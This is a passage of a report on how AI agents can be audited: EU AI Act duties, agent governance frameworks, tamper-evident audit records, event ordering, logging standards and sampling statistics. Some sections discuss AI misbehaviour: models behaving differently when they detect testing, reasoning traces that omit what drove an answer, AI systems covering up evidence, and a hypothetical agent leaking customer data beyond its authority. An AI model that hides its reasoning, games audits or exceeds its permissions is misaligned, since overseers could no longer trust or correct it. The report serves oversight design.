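The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore release a recruitment agent in November 2027 and stay outside the rules as long as it avoids major redesigns. That may be hard with agents, whose developers often replace the underlying model, but the exemption's scope depends on how "significant" is interpreted.

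Lawmakers said they delayed the duties partly because technical standards were late. The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Companies now know the dates, but they may have to show effective oversight before there is an agreed way to test it.

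### Duties for the models behind the agents

An agent usually runs on a general-purpose model. The Act has placed separate duties on providers of these models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. According to the Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers, providers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice for meeting these duties.

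These duties apply even when an agent is not high-risk, so they partly fill the gap left by the classification rules. But they fall on the model's developer and concern the model's risks. The example organisation could run its agents on a compliant model and still wrongly give them access to customer files. The developer's risk assessment would not show which of the day's 480,000 actions were breaches.

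The 2026 amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI. The office now supervises agents built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group provides both. It can inspect premises, order a company to explain its systems, and require it to keep data and documents. It can act on a complaint and must publish its decisions on non-compliance. The company can see the file and defend itself, and the Court of Justice can review the decision. These rules do much to make decisions public and open to challenge, but they still don't provide a way to measure whether oversight is effective.

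### Frameworks written for agents

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) survey rules and industry practice for agents as of July 2026. Their report came out of a meeting in Singapore that May and accompanies the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities for AI safety.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, issued by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, calls on organisations to decide in advance where an agent must stop for human approval. Its four triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries the user has set. It also calls for each agent to have an identity, to help track its behaviour and establish who is accountable for it.

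This is more practical for agents than Article 14 because it directs attention to actions where approval can still prevent harm and doesn't ask people to approve everything. But each organisation has to interpret every trigger for itself. Outlier behaviour, for example, depends on what the organisation considers normal. If an agent has sent customer names to the same unauthorised address every night for a month, another transfer may not look unusual.

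In 2026, NIST, the US federal standards institute, and its AI centre, CAISI, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to produce standards for AI agents. Related work includes a public request for information on agent security and a project on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. NIST also plans reports on security controls that will cover threats involving several agents. None of this work yet requires a particular kind of log or amount of human review.

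The companies' replies to the request raise issues that such a standard would have to resolve. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. Perplexity and Anthropic described approval fatigue as a central weakness. OpenAI warned that an incident may result from "the specific order and combination of tool calls" rather than from a single failure. A standard that judged each call separately would miss such incidents. All four companies sell AI products and would benefit from lighter approval requirements, but independent evidence also supports the concern about fatigue.

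China's *AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0*, from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, calls for operators of large-model services to keep logs of system and user activity. For highly autonomous operations, it also calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control", which let people halt the system quickly. The framework does not have the same force as a statute, although Bengio and colleagues describe these measures as mandates. TC260 is also developing a basic safety specification for agents.

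China's computer emergency response centre has recommended a complete mechanism for auditing the operational logs of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. A 2026 guide from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central register where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certification. Such a register could help a customer find out who is responsible for an unfamiliar agent, but it would not show what the agent had recently done. A stop control, like the one in Article 14, helps only if a person or an automated system can detect when it is needed.

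### Does agreement on principles give a common measure?

The companion report organises its survey around ten principles. Agents should have only the access they need (least privilege), a traceable identity and auditable records. Developers should validate agents before deployment, test their resistance to attack and examine how they behave in groups. During operation, someone should check that an agent still behaves as it did when approved (runtime assurance), and people should be able to interrupt it, understand its decisions and oversee it.

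Bengio and colleagues found these principles by comparing research and developers' documents with laws, standards and official guidance. When a principle appeared independently in several sources, they took this as a sign of convergence. This method can show that many institutions recommend the same thing, but it reveals little about how firmly they require it. A European statute, a set of international principles and security advice for one open-source product can all count towards the same finding. Some contributors also work for companies whose practices the report cites. Bengio and colleagues call their findings exploratory and say there is less convergence on agents than in more established areas of AI risk.

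They report that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident (people can detect later changes) and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. The official passages the report quotes only partly support this finding. Article 12 requires automatic logs, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) call for records that let people inquire into a system's outcomes, and the Chinese documents call for operational logs. None of these passages mentions tamper-evidence. The concrete examples of it come from industry, such as IBM's proposal to tie each action to a cryptographic chain of evidence.

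The principle of human oversight has a similar gap. The companion report accepts that people cannot approve every action and recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. This is reasonable, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough and how to measure it. If the example organisation relied on its reviewers' findings, an agent could appear reliable because the reviewers had missed its breaches.

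Suppose the example organisation and a competitor both keep automatic logs, have a working stop button and require approval for irreversible actions. The example organisation counts every outgoing email containing customer data as irreversible, so its staff review thousands of requests a day. The competitor counts only the deletion of a database, so its staff review three a day. The example organisation logs the contents of each message, while the competitor logs only the time and the recipient. An assessor could find that both follow the principles on auditability, interruptibility and human oversight, and a customer could not tell from those verdicts which organisation was more likely to leak their data.

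## What record lets outsiders reconstruct actions spread across many systems?

To judge what an agent did, an outsider needs an audit record, which is a log entry with a fixed structure made for that purpose. A log that holds only the time and recipient of each message may satisfy a duty to keep logs, but it can't show whether a message contained a customer's name. If the action passed through several companies, the outsider also has to match their separate records, put them in order, and check that nobody has altered them.

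### Debugging logs and audit records

Programmers write most logs for themselves, to find out why software failed. The programmer of each part records whatever seems useful, in whatever format is convenient. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design for controlling agents inside companies and contrasts these debugging logs with audit records. A regulator may read an audit record long afterwards, without access to the rest of the system, so every record has the same fields and makes sense on its own. The system also produces a record for every decision, whether or not a programmer thought to log it.

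Suppose the supplier's agent from the earlier example sends a customer's complaint to the translation service at one in the morning. A debugging log might show that a call to the service succeeded after 340 milliseconds. This is useful to someone investigating slow translations, but it doesn't reveal that the text contained a name, or who had allowed the supplier to pass it on. An audit record of the same action could look like this:

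| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Supplier's complaints agent, copy 31, running version 4.2 of its model |
| Principal | The example organisation, for which the supplier handles complaints |
| Delegation chain | Organisation's head of customer service → its complaints agent → its forwarding agent → supplier's agent |
| Authority relied on | Supply contract, clause 9: the supplier may use customer data to repair goods |
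| Input | Summary of complaint 5817, received from the forwarding agent |
| Action | Sent the full summary, including the customer's name, to the translation service |
| Result | The service accepted the text and returned a translation |
| Time | 3 November, 01:00:07 by the supplier's clock |
| Rule version | Data rule, version 3, in force since 1 September |

The principal and the delegation chain show that the supplier's agent was handling the organisation's data on its behalf. The action field shows that a name went to another company. Clause 9 allows the supplier to use customer data for repairs but doesn't mention passing it on, so the transfer looks like a breach. Another assessor might read clause 9 differently and argue that translating a complaint is part of repairing the goods, but both assessors would still agree on what the agent did.

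The version fields prevent less obvious mistakes. If the organisation starts permitting translation services in December, an auditor who reads the record in January could apply the new rule and wrongly clear the November transfer. Developers also replace the models behind their agents, so an agent with the same name may behave differently in November and January.

Tallam's record also includes what the software controlling the agent decided, the policy clauses behind that decision, and whether each of the network, identity, device and data controls carried it out. An auditor can then distinguish a transfer that the controls allowed from one that they should have blocked but didn't. The control software follows fixed rules, so anyone who runs it again on the recorded information should get the same decision. That would help an organisation contest a verdict, because it could point to the clause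 responsible.

### Identifying the agent and its authority

The agent field is useful only if each identifier belongs to one agent. Many programs access other services with an API key, a fixed secret string. If all 500 agents in the example shared one key, a supplier could tell from its log that the organisation had called, but not which agent had made the call.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, report that companies have more than 80 software identities, including agents, service accounts and keys, for every human one. They recommend SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. They also describe the Agent Card, a file that declares what an agent can do and how other agents should authenticate with it. The card is part of a protocol that Google published in 2025 for communication between agents. Other agents use the card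 to decide whether to delegate a task, but it doesn't prove which model is running.

Some agents exist for only a few minutes. An agent may start several copies of itself, give each a part of the task, and shut them down when they finish. Each copy needs its own identifier, linked to the agent that started it, and the organisation has to keep a record of these identifiers and links after the copies are gone.

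An audit record must also show whom the agent was acting for. The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it log in as an employee, but then every log will attribute its actions to that employee. An on-behalf-of credential avoids this by naming both the agent and the employee. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, has a procedure for issuing such credentials. The agent presents the employee's credential along with its own and receives a new one, which also lists what the agent may do. The service that receives the new credential can then record both names.

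OAuth's token exchange standard lets a credential list earlier actors, one nested inside another, so Tallam's objection that these credentials do not natively represent the whole delegation chain is slightly too harsh. However, services must ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access, so the list can help an auditor but does not limit what an agent can do. Tallam's more serious objection is that an agent can request and receive broader rights than an intermediary in the chain had.

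Tallam's remedy is attenuation, meaning that nobody can pass on more authority than they have. Each member of the chain has a set of permitted actions, which must lie within the set of the member before it. The last agent may do only what appears in every set and has not expired. In the example, the head of customer service may read complaints, share them with approved suppliers and issue refunds. The organisation's two agents may read and share complaints, while the supplier's agent may only read them. Sending complaints to a translation service is in none of these sets, so nobody in the chain could have authorised it.

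Each delegator also signs their step digitally. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, but anyone can check it, so the supplier couldn't add a permission afterwards without forging the organisation's signature. The chain can still be valid when the permissions aren't sensible, for example when a manager gives every agent every permission.

Delegation is hardest to follow between companies. Kurtz and Krawiecka call every point where one agent delegates to another a potential accountability gap, and say that delegation through Google's protocol still lacks accountability that others can verify cryptographically. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents within one organisation, agents of several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents on the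 open internet. An organisation has less control in each successive setting. The example organisation can require audit records from its own 500 agents and, through its supply contracts, from its suppliers. But it can't demand records from the translation service, because the supplier chose that service and the organisation has no contract with it.

### Putting events in the right order

An auditor who sorts several companies' records by time can get the order of events wrong, because computer clocks disagree. Computers regularly correct their clocks over the network, but small errors remain, and a badly configured machine can be off by seconds or minutes. When agents respond to each other within a second, even a small error can make a response appear to come before the action that caused it.

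In 1978, the American computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed how to order events without relying on clocks. He defined a relation called "happened before", written a → b, as follows:

- If a and b occur in the same system and a comes first, then a → b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
- If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

If neither a → b nor b → a, the events are concurrent. No message could have carried information from one to the other, so neither could have influenced the other, regardless of their timestamps.

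Lamport also gave an algorithm for numbering events. Each system keeps a counter and adds 1 for every event. When it sends a message, it attaches the counter's current value. The receiving system takes the larger of that value and its own counter, adds 1, and uses the result as its new count. So whenever a → b, a has a lower number than b.

Suppose that on the night of the complaint the organisation's clock is right, the supplier's is five seconds fast and the translation service's is four seconds slow. Their counters stand at 12, 30 and 7.

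| Event | Actual time | Time in that system's log | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation sends the summary | 01:00:00 | 01:00:00 | 13 |
| Supplier receives it | 01:00:01 | 01:00:06 | 31 |
| Supplier sends it to the translation service | 01:00:02 | 01:00:07 | 32 |
| Translation service stores it | 01:00:03 | 00:59:59 | 33 |

According to the logged times, the translation service stored the customer's name a second before the organisation sent it. An assessor might conclude that the name came from somewhere else and look for a second leak. The counters give the right order. The supplier received a message numbered 13, but its own counter was already at 30, so it raised the counter to 31. It sent the summary on as number 32, and the translation service's counter jumped from 7 to 33.

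However, a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened earlier. Suppose the organisation withdraws the supplier's permission to handle complaints at 01:00:01 but doesn't tell the supplier until morning. The withdrawal is event 14 at the organisation, and the supplier's transfer is event 32. The two events are concurrent, and no message about the withdrawal had reached the supplier, so it would be unfair to conclude that the supplier ignored it. With vector clocks, a later refinement, each system keeps a count for every system, so the supplier's record would show that it knew of the organisation's events only up to number 13.

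Auditors still need ordinary timestamps, for example to determine whether a rule that took effect at midnight applied to an action. An audit record should therefore state how far off the clock could have been. If the possible error is five seconds, an action logged two minutes after midnight clearly falls under the new rule, but one logged two seconds after midnight may not. A standard can cap this error, as the rules for automated trading do.

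Shared trace identifiers make the records easier to find. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for recording what software does, gives each job a long random number that the software passes along with every call to another system. Each step's record also includes its own number and the number of the step that started it. If all three companies in the example kept these identifiers, someone with access to their logs could search for a single number and see the complaint's whole route. These links between steps also show which step led to which, while counters show only a possible order.

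OpenTelemetry grew out of debugging, however, and many companies keep only a sample of traces to save storage. If the example organisation, which has 48 breaches a day, kept 1 per cent of its traces, it would retain the trace of about one breach every two days. A company may also drop or replace identifiers that arrive from outside, which breaks the link where responsibility passes to somebody else.

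Tallam's audit records contain similar identifiers, which link each step's record to the ones before and after it. An auditor who has only the supplier's record can tell that the translation service should also have one, and ask for it.

### Detecting later changes

The organisation that keeps the records may have a motive to alter them once a customer complains. A tamper-evident record lets others detect alterations, though it doesn't prevent them.

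The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the system hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash. If someone later removes the customer's name from entry 1,000, that entry's hash changes and so does every hash after it. Anyone who has kept the day's final hash can recalculate the chain and see that it no longer matches. The same happens if someone deletes an entry or swaps two. But to confirm that one early entry belongs to the day's chain, an auditor has to work through nearly all of the 480,000 entries.

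A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The system hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. With four entries, H₁ to H₄ are the hashes of the entries, H₁₂ is the hash of H₁ and H₂ together, H₃₄ is the hash of H₃ and H₄ together, and the root is the hash of H₁₂ and H₃₄ together.

To prove that entry 3 belongs to this tree, the organisation gives the auditor the entry, H₄ and H₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get H₃, combines it with H₄ to get H₃₄, and combines that with H₁₂. If the result equals the root, the entry was in the tree. The proof takes two hashes for four entries and one more each time the number of entries doubles, so for n entries it takes at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. The day's 480,000 entries are fewer than 2¹⁹ (524,288), so a proof for one of them takes about 19 hashes, or 608 bytes. If a single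 tree held six months of entries, about 88 million, a proof would take 27 hashes.

This could also help a customer who contests a verdict. The organisation could send the customer the entry about their complaint and 19 hashes. The customer could then use free software to check them against the root without seeing anybody else's data.

None of this works if only the organisation has the root, because it could change an entry and calculate a new root. It has to publish the root or send it to an outside party, such as a regulator. If it does so only at midnight, it has 23 hours to alter the record of a leak that happened at one in the morning. An hourly root would cut that time to an hour at most, cover 20,000 entries, and need only 15 hashes per proof. Recipients should also compare the roots they receive, since a dishonest organisation could give the regulator one root and its customers another.

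Tallam combines these methods with a signature on every record. In tests, a reference implementation detected tampering as designed, which is unsurprising because the cryptography is standard. Tallam leaves evaluating the full design with live agents to later work.

### Certificate Transparency

The web already uses Merkle trees in this way. When someone opens their bank's website, the browser checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's cryptographic key belongs to the bank. In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone then used them to spy on internet users in Iran. The sites' owners had no systematic way to learn that such certificates existed.

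Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, published as a specification in 2013. Certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs, which store them in Merkle trees. The log's operator replies with a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically 24 hours, and regularly publishes a signed root of the tree. Anyone can request a proof that a certificate is in the log, or that a newer root includes everything an older one covered. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never asked for. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that Symantec, then a large certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

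The logs are fairly complete because browsers give certificate authorities a reason to use them. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has rejected newly issued public certificates that lack signed promises from log operators to record them, so an unlogged certificate is useless for most attacks on Chrome users. Under a similar rule for agents, the supplier's system could refuse any message without a signed receipt from an independent log. But the rule would depend on recipients being willing to enforce it, and a service that stores everything it receives may accept messages without receipts.

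Agents' actions are harder to check than certificates in two other ways. Anyone can search the certificate logs because certificates are public, but agents' actions often involve private data, and outsiders would see only hashes unless the organisation showed them an entry. Site owners know straight away whether they requested a certificate, while someone has to read contracts to judge whether a data transfer was authorised. Certificate Transparency is therefore good evidence that outsiders can detect altered records on a very large scale, but weaker evidence that they could find breaches among agents' actions.

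### Missing and false entries

A Merkle tree protects only the entries added to it. If an agent sends a file and no software records the transfer, the tree and all its proofs will still be valid.

Sequence numbers can reveal some omissions. Each agent in the example takes 960 actions a day, and the recording software could number them. If an agent's entries for a day run from 40,001 to 40,960 but the auditor finds only 957, three are missing. This works only if the software that assigns the numbers detects every action. It should therefore be separate from the agent, for example at a gateway through which all calls to other systems must pass. Tallam's claim that records are complete by construction relies on a similar arrangement. But an agent that bypasses the gateway leaves neither an entry nor a gap in the numbers.

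Outsiders can check an organisation's records against those of the companies it deals with. If the organisation's records show 3,000 messages to a supplier in one day and the supplier's show 3,002, two messages need explaining. The comparison is stronger when both companies publish their roots before seeing the other's records, because neither can then adjust its own to match. The comparison doesn't help if the recipient keeps no records or has its own reasons to hide the transfer.

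Auditors will often have only some of the records. Tallam wants them to be able to set an outer limit that contains everything the agents did and that each additional record can only narrow. Suppose the translation service refuses to hand over its log. The supplier's record shows that one summary containing one name reached the service. The service may have kept the name, passed it on or deleted it at once, and the auditor has to allow for all three possibilities until further evidence rules some out. The auditor must not take a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

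Tallam tested this on a thousand simulated workflows and reports that the reconstruction never left out an action that had taken place. By the paper's definition, the limit should narrow or stay the same as more records become available, but Tallam says the test also confirmed that the reconstruction "never shrinks", so it is unclear whether the test measured the property as defined. The simulation also can't show how often real agents act outside the recorded channels.

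An entry can also be false. If the supplier's agent writes that the text contained no personal data, the tree preserves that statement whether or not it is true. Having the gateway store the message itself, or at least a hash of it, is safer than relying on the agent's description. The authority field is also just a claim until somebody compares it with the contract.

Some developers also log an agent's written reasoning, which can help people understand a mistake but may not reflect what drove the action. Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that when a hint in a question had changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but an auditor who reads "I checked that the recipient was authorised" should still look for a record of the check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned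 in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should therefore treat the tools for observing them as security-critical.

### Personal data and trade secrets in the records

An audit record detailed enough to prove a leak may contain the leaked data. Six months of records from the example organisation would include the contents of millions of messages about customers and suppliers, prices, contract terms and the instructions the organisation gives its agents. A thief who copied these records would get far more than any single agent had leaked. Even sending them to an outside auditor would transfer personal data, which the organisation's rule forbids without authorisation.

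The organisation could store less, since Tallam's design lets the system remove a field before sealing a record if policy forbids storing that field in plain text. The record might then show only the category of data in a message, such as "name" or "none". But the auditor would have to trust whichever software chose the category. If that software examined the overnight queries from the earlier example one at a time, it could label them all "none", and nobody could later discover that together they identified a customer.

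A better compromise is to encrypt the contents and store them separately from the rest of the record. Auditors could then search by agent, recipient and time, and ask for the contents only where something looked wrong or a customer complained. Someone other than the organisation would need the power to grant that access, because otherwise the organisation could refuse it when it matters most.

If a hashed entry consists only of a customer's name, anyone can hash a list of common names and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this kind of guessing.

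Deleting old records is also a problem, because a hash chain breaks when an entry disappears. Tallam suggests keeping the Merkle roots and the proofs for deleted entries, or openly accepting a date before which nobody can check that the set is complete. Storage is a minor obstacle, since the hashes of all 88 million entries from six months would take up about 2.8 gigabytes. They would show whether a copy of an entry that turned up later was genuine, but they couldn't be used to recover a deleted entry's contents.

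### What the two logging standards cover

Two standards in preparation are meant to give providers a common way to meet the logging duty in Article 12 of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general. The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). The consultant Adam Leon Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one relates it to the Act. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

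The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, which circulated in Europe as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers how to design logging systems, which events to log, what to record about them, and how to store and access the logs. Triggers for logging come from normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, and include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, and changes in a model's behaviour over time. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and this can change as the system interacts with other AI systems. The draft also states that logging adds cost and can slow a system down.

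According to a clause-by-clause summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, the information to record includes error codes, severity, failed operations, recovery attempts, timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. Much of this resembles a good debugging log. In the example, the transfer to the translation service succeeded without error, so error details would not reveal the breach. The draft also lists the transmission of user information as a trigger, which might produce an entry, but VDE's summary doesn't mention a delegation chain or the authority for an action.

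VDE also notes that the draft does not impose a fixed schema and that its annex offers a data structure only as an example. This makes sense for a standard that covers lifts as well as chatbots. But the draft, like Article 12, lets companies keep records that an auditor can't compare. VDE reports that third parties may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed.

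The European draft contains several provisions that would help with agents. It defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur, so a missing confirmation from a supplier could count. Providers would have to keep reassessing which events to log and choose a level of traceability based on the hazards they have identified. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, they would have to keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. This could help the customer who discovers a leak in the seventh month, after the Act's six-month minimum has passed. A leak could count as harm because CEN's definition includes interference with fundamental rights, which in the EU include the protection of personal data. However, the longer period would apply only if the provider had recognised the hazard.

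The draft treats traceability too narrowly for this example. Under Article 12, it means that an authority or provider can reconstruct enough to verify that a system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A complaint-handling agent could pass that test on the night it leaked the customer's name, because it was handling a complaint at the time. To judge the leak against the data rule, an assessor would still need to know who authorised the transfer.

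Neither document was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final-draft stage, after a vote on the earlier draft that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, dates the planned standard to 2026. The European draft was sent to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026, and its listed publication date is 30 May 2027. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had set the last quarter of 2026 as the target for key standards under the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the first approval came in June 2026, for EN 18286 on quality management. If the European logging standard is published on its listed date, providers of standalone high-risk systems will have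 about six months to adopt it before their duties begin in December 2027.

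## How much can an audit of a sample say about continuous behaviour?

Even if the example organisation kept a perfect audit record of all 480,000 actions a day, somebody would still have to judge them. Financial auditors have long checked some invoices and drawn a conclusion about the rest. The same method works for agents' actions, but because breaches are rare, it takes more checks than most people would guess. Agents also change, so the conclusion soon goes out of date.

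### What a clean sample shows

Let p be the share of actions that breach the rule. If an auditor picks n actions independently at random, all of them comply with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the example, p is 1 in 10,000 and the twenty reviewers check 9,600 actions a day. If they recognised every breach they saw, they would find at least one on 62 per cent of days. On the other 38 per cent they would find nothing, even though the agents had committed 48 breaches on those days too.

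An auditor who finds no breaches can use the formula to work out which breach rates are still plausible. Auditors often use the conventional 95 per cent confidence level, which requires (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) uses the same exact formula to plan audits. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the auditor needs about 3/p checks. By this "rule of three", an auditor who has made n clean checks can say with 95 per cent confidence that the breach rate is below 3/n.

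The auditor therefore needs about 30,000 clean checks (29,956 by the exact formula) to say that breaches are rarer than 1 in 10,000. The twenty reviewers could do these in just over three days. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent work unattended after only ten clean approvals. Ten clean trials can't rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time.

The 95 per cent means that if one action in 10,000 were a breach, only one audit in twenty would find no breaches. It is not the probability that breaches are that rare. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports a similarly unlikely result. A random scheduler with an exact success rate of 1 in 70 failed all 256 generated tasks it attempted, which had a probability of about 2.5 per cent. Repeatedly resampling the observed results, a common way of estimating uncertainty, gave an error band of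 zero width, because resampling can't produce an event that nobody has observed.

A clean audit may also rule out less harm than it seems to. If just under 1 in 10,000 actions were a breach, the organisation could still commit almost 48 breaches a day. To show that it commits fewer than one a day, the auditor would need 1.44 million clean checks, which is the number of actions the agents take in three days.

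If the auditor finds a breach, the required sample grows. *CORE-RL* (2026), which concerns software trained by trial and error, calculates how many trials are needed to show with 90 per cent confidence that failures occur less than 5 per cent of the time: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. In the example, at 95 per cent confidence, one breach would raise the requirement from 30,000 checks to about 47,000, and two to about 63,000.

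The auditor has to fix the sample size in advance or use statistical methods designed for stopping early, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes about the same calculation. Otherwise, an organisation can keep trying until it gets a clean result by chance. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000, it has a 5 per cent chance of a clean audit of 30,000 actions. If it commissions twenty such audits, it has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one clean result, which it could publish while withholding the rest.

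### When reviewers miss breaches

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every breach they look at. If they catch only 13.6 per cent, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, a check reveals a breach with probability 0.136p, and the auditor needs about 3/(0.136p) clean checks.

| Claim, at 95 per cent confidence | Clean checks if reviewers catch every breach | Clean checks if they catch 13.6 per cent |
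|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 breach in 1,000 actions | 2,995 | about 22,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 220,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 480,000 (one a day) | about 1.44 million | about 10.6 million |

The twenty reviewers would now need 23 days instead of three for the claim about 1 in 10,000, and three years for the claim about one breach a day.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch every kind of breach. If they judge queries one at a time, they will miss the overnight series of queries that together identified a customer, however many they check. Planting known breaches to test reviewers would measure the catch rate only for the kinds of breach the organisation thought to plant.

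### How agents break the assumptions

Once a day has passed, an auditor can easily make independent draws by picking individual actions at random from the complete log. Whether the breaches come in clusters then doesn't matter, but it matters a great deal if the auditor saves time by reading long stretches of activity. Suppose that one faulty agent commits all 48 of the day's breaches. A random sample of 9,600 actions has a 62 per cent chance of including at least one breach. If the auditor instead reads the whole day's work of ten randomly chosen agents, also 9,600 actions, the chance of including the faulty agent is 2 per cent.

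Predicting future conduct is harder because an agent's successive actions on the same task are not independent trials. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* therefore treats the calculated number of checks as a minimum. The 500 agents may also run on the same model and share its faults. If that model mishandles month-end reports, the organisation could commit 1,440 breaches on the last day of a 30-day month and none on the other 29. The average would still be 48 a day, but an auditor could check every action from the 1st to the 29th without finding a breach.

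Some AI models behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) calculates how badly this could mislead an auditor. The example is an imagined system that fails in 6 per cent of cases, above the permitted 5 per cent, but fails 60 per cent less often when it recognises a test. In an audit of 400 cases, the system would wrongly pass with a probability of 74 per cent if it recognised every test, 9 per cent if it recognised half of them and 0.2 per cent if it recognised none. The numbers are invented, so they don't measure how serious the problem is in any real model.

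As a remedy, deVadoss proposes auditing a random sample of real work. Before the work starts, the auditor chooses which actions to check, for example the 17th and the 4,203rd, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, such as a hash of the list combined with a long random number. This keeps the agents from learning which actions will be checked and stops the auditor from swapping inconvenient ones later. Someone independent must judge the results, since an organisation that judged its own sample could call every action compliant. Auditors still need staged tests for rare emergencies, which a sample of real work is unlikely to include.

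### How long a verdict lasts

Samples taken before an update are evidence about the old system. If the example organisation replaces its agents' model after 200,000 clean checks, those checks may suggest what to expect from the new model, but the confidence level no longer applies. At a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, the reviewers need 23 days to complete an audit, so an organisation that updates its agents monthly would have a valid verdict for about one week in four.

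deVadoss would write the audit's limits into its verdict. The verdict would include a failure rate, a confidence level, the mix of work covered and an expiry date. It would apply only to one frozen configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools and memory, and any change to that configuration would make it invalid. The organisation might then announce that "version 4.2 of our complaints agents breached data rule 3 in fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions, with 95 per cent confidence, valid until 1 March or the next change", which would be more useful to a customer than the word "compliant".

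Taken literally, though, the rule would leave many agents permanently without a valid verdict, because an agent that keeps notes changes its own memory every day. A standard could instead list which changes require a new audit. The list should clearly include a new model or a new tool. A reworded instruction is harder to classify, since small changes in wording can alter what a model does.

Frequent re-auditing gives an unacceptable system more chances to pass by luck. In deVadoss's simulations of 24 successive audits, repeating the same test let at least one borderline unacceptable system pass in 23 per cent of sequences. Halving the permitted error each time reduced this to 1 per cent, but then only 21 per cent of the acceptable systems passed, so a regulator has to decide whether it is worse to pass unacceptable systems or to fail acceptable ones.

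### Looking harder where the risk is

Auditors can give some actions a higher chance of selection than others. In stratified sampling, they divide the actions into groups, called strata, and sample each group separately. A risk-weighted sample takes a larger share from the groups where breaches are more likely or would do more harm.

Suppose that 24,000 of the day's 480,000 actions send something outside the organisation, and that these include 40 of the 48 breaches. A simple random sample of 9,600 actions would include, on average, 480 outgoing actions and about one breach. If the reviewers instead check 4,800 outgoing actions and 4,800 others, they will find about eight breaches on average, still assuming that they recognise the breaches they see.

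Scaling up eight breaches in 9,600 checks gives an estimate of 400 a day, which is far too high because the reviewers deliberately checked more of the actions where breaches were common. To correct for this, the auditor counts each breach as one divided by the probability that its action was selected. The reviewers checked one in five outgoing actions and one in 95 of the others, so an outgoing breach counts as 5 and any other breach counts as 95. With all eight breaches among outgoing actions, the estimate is 8 × 5 = 40 a day.

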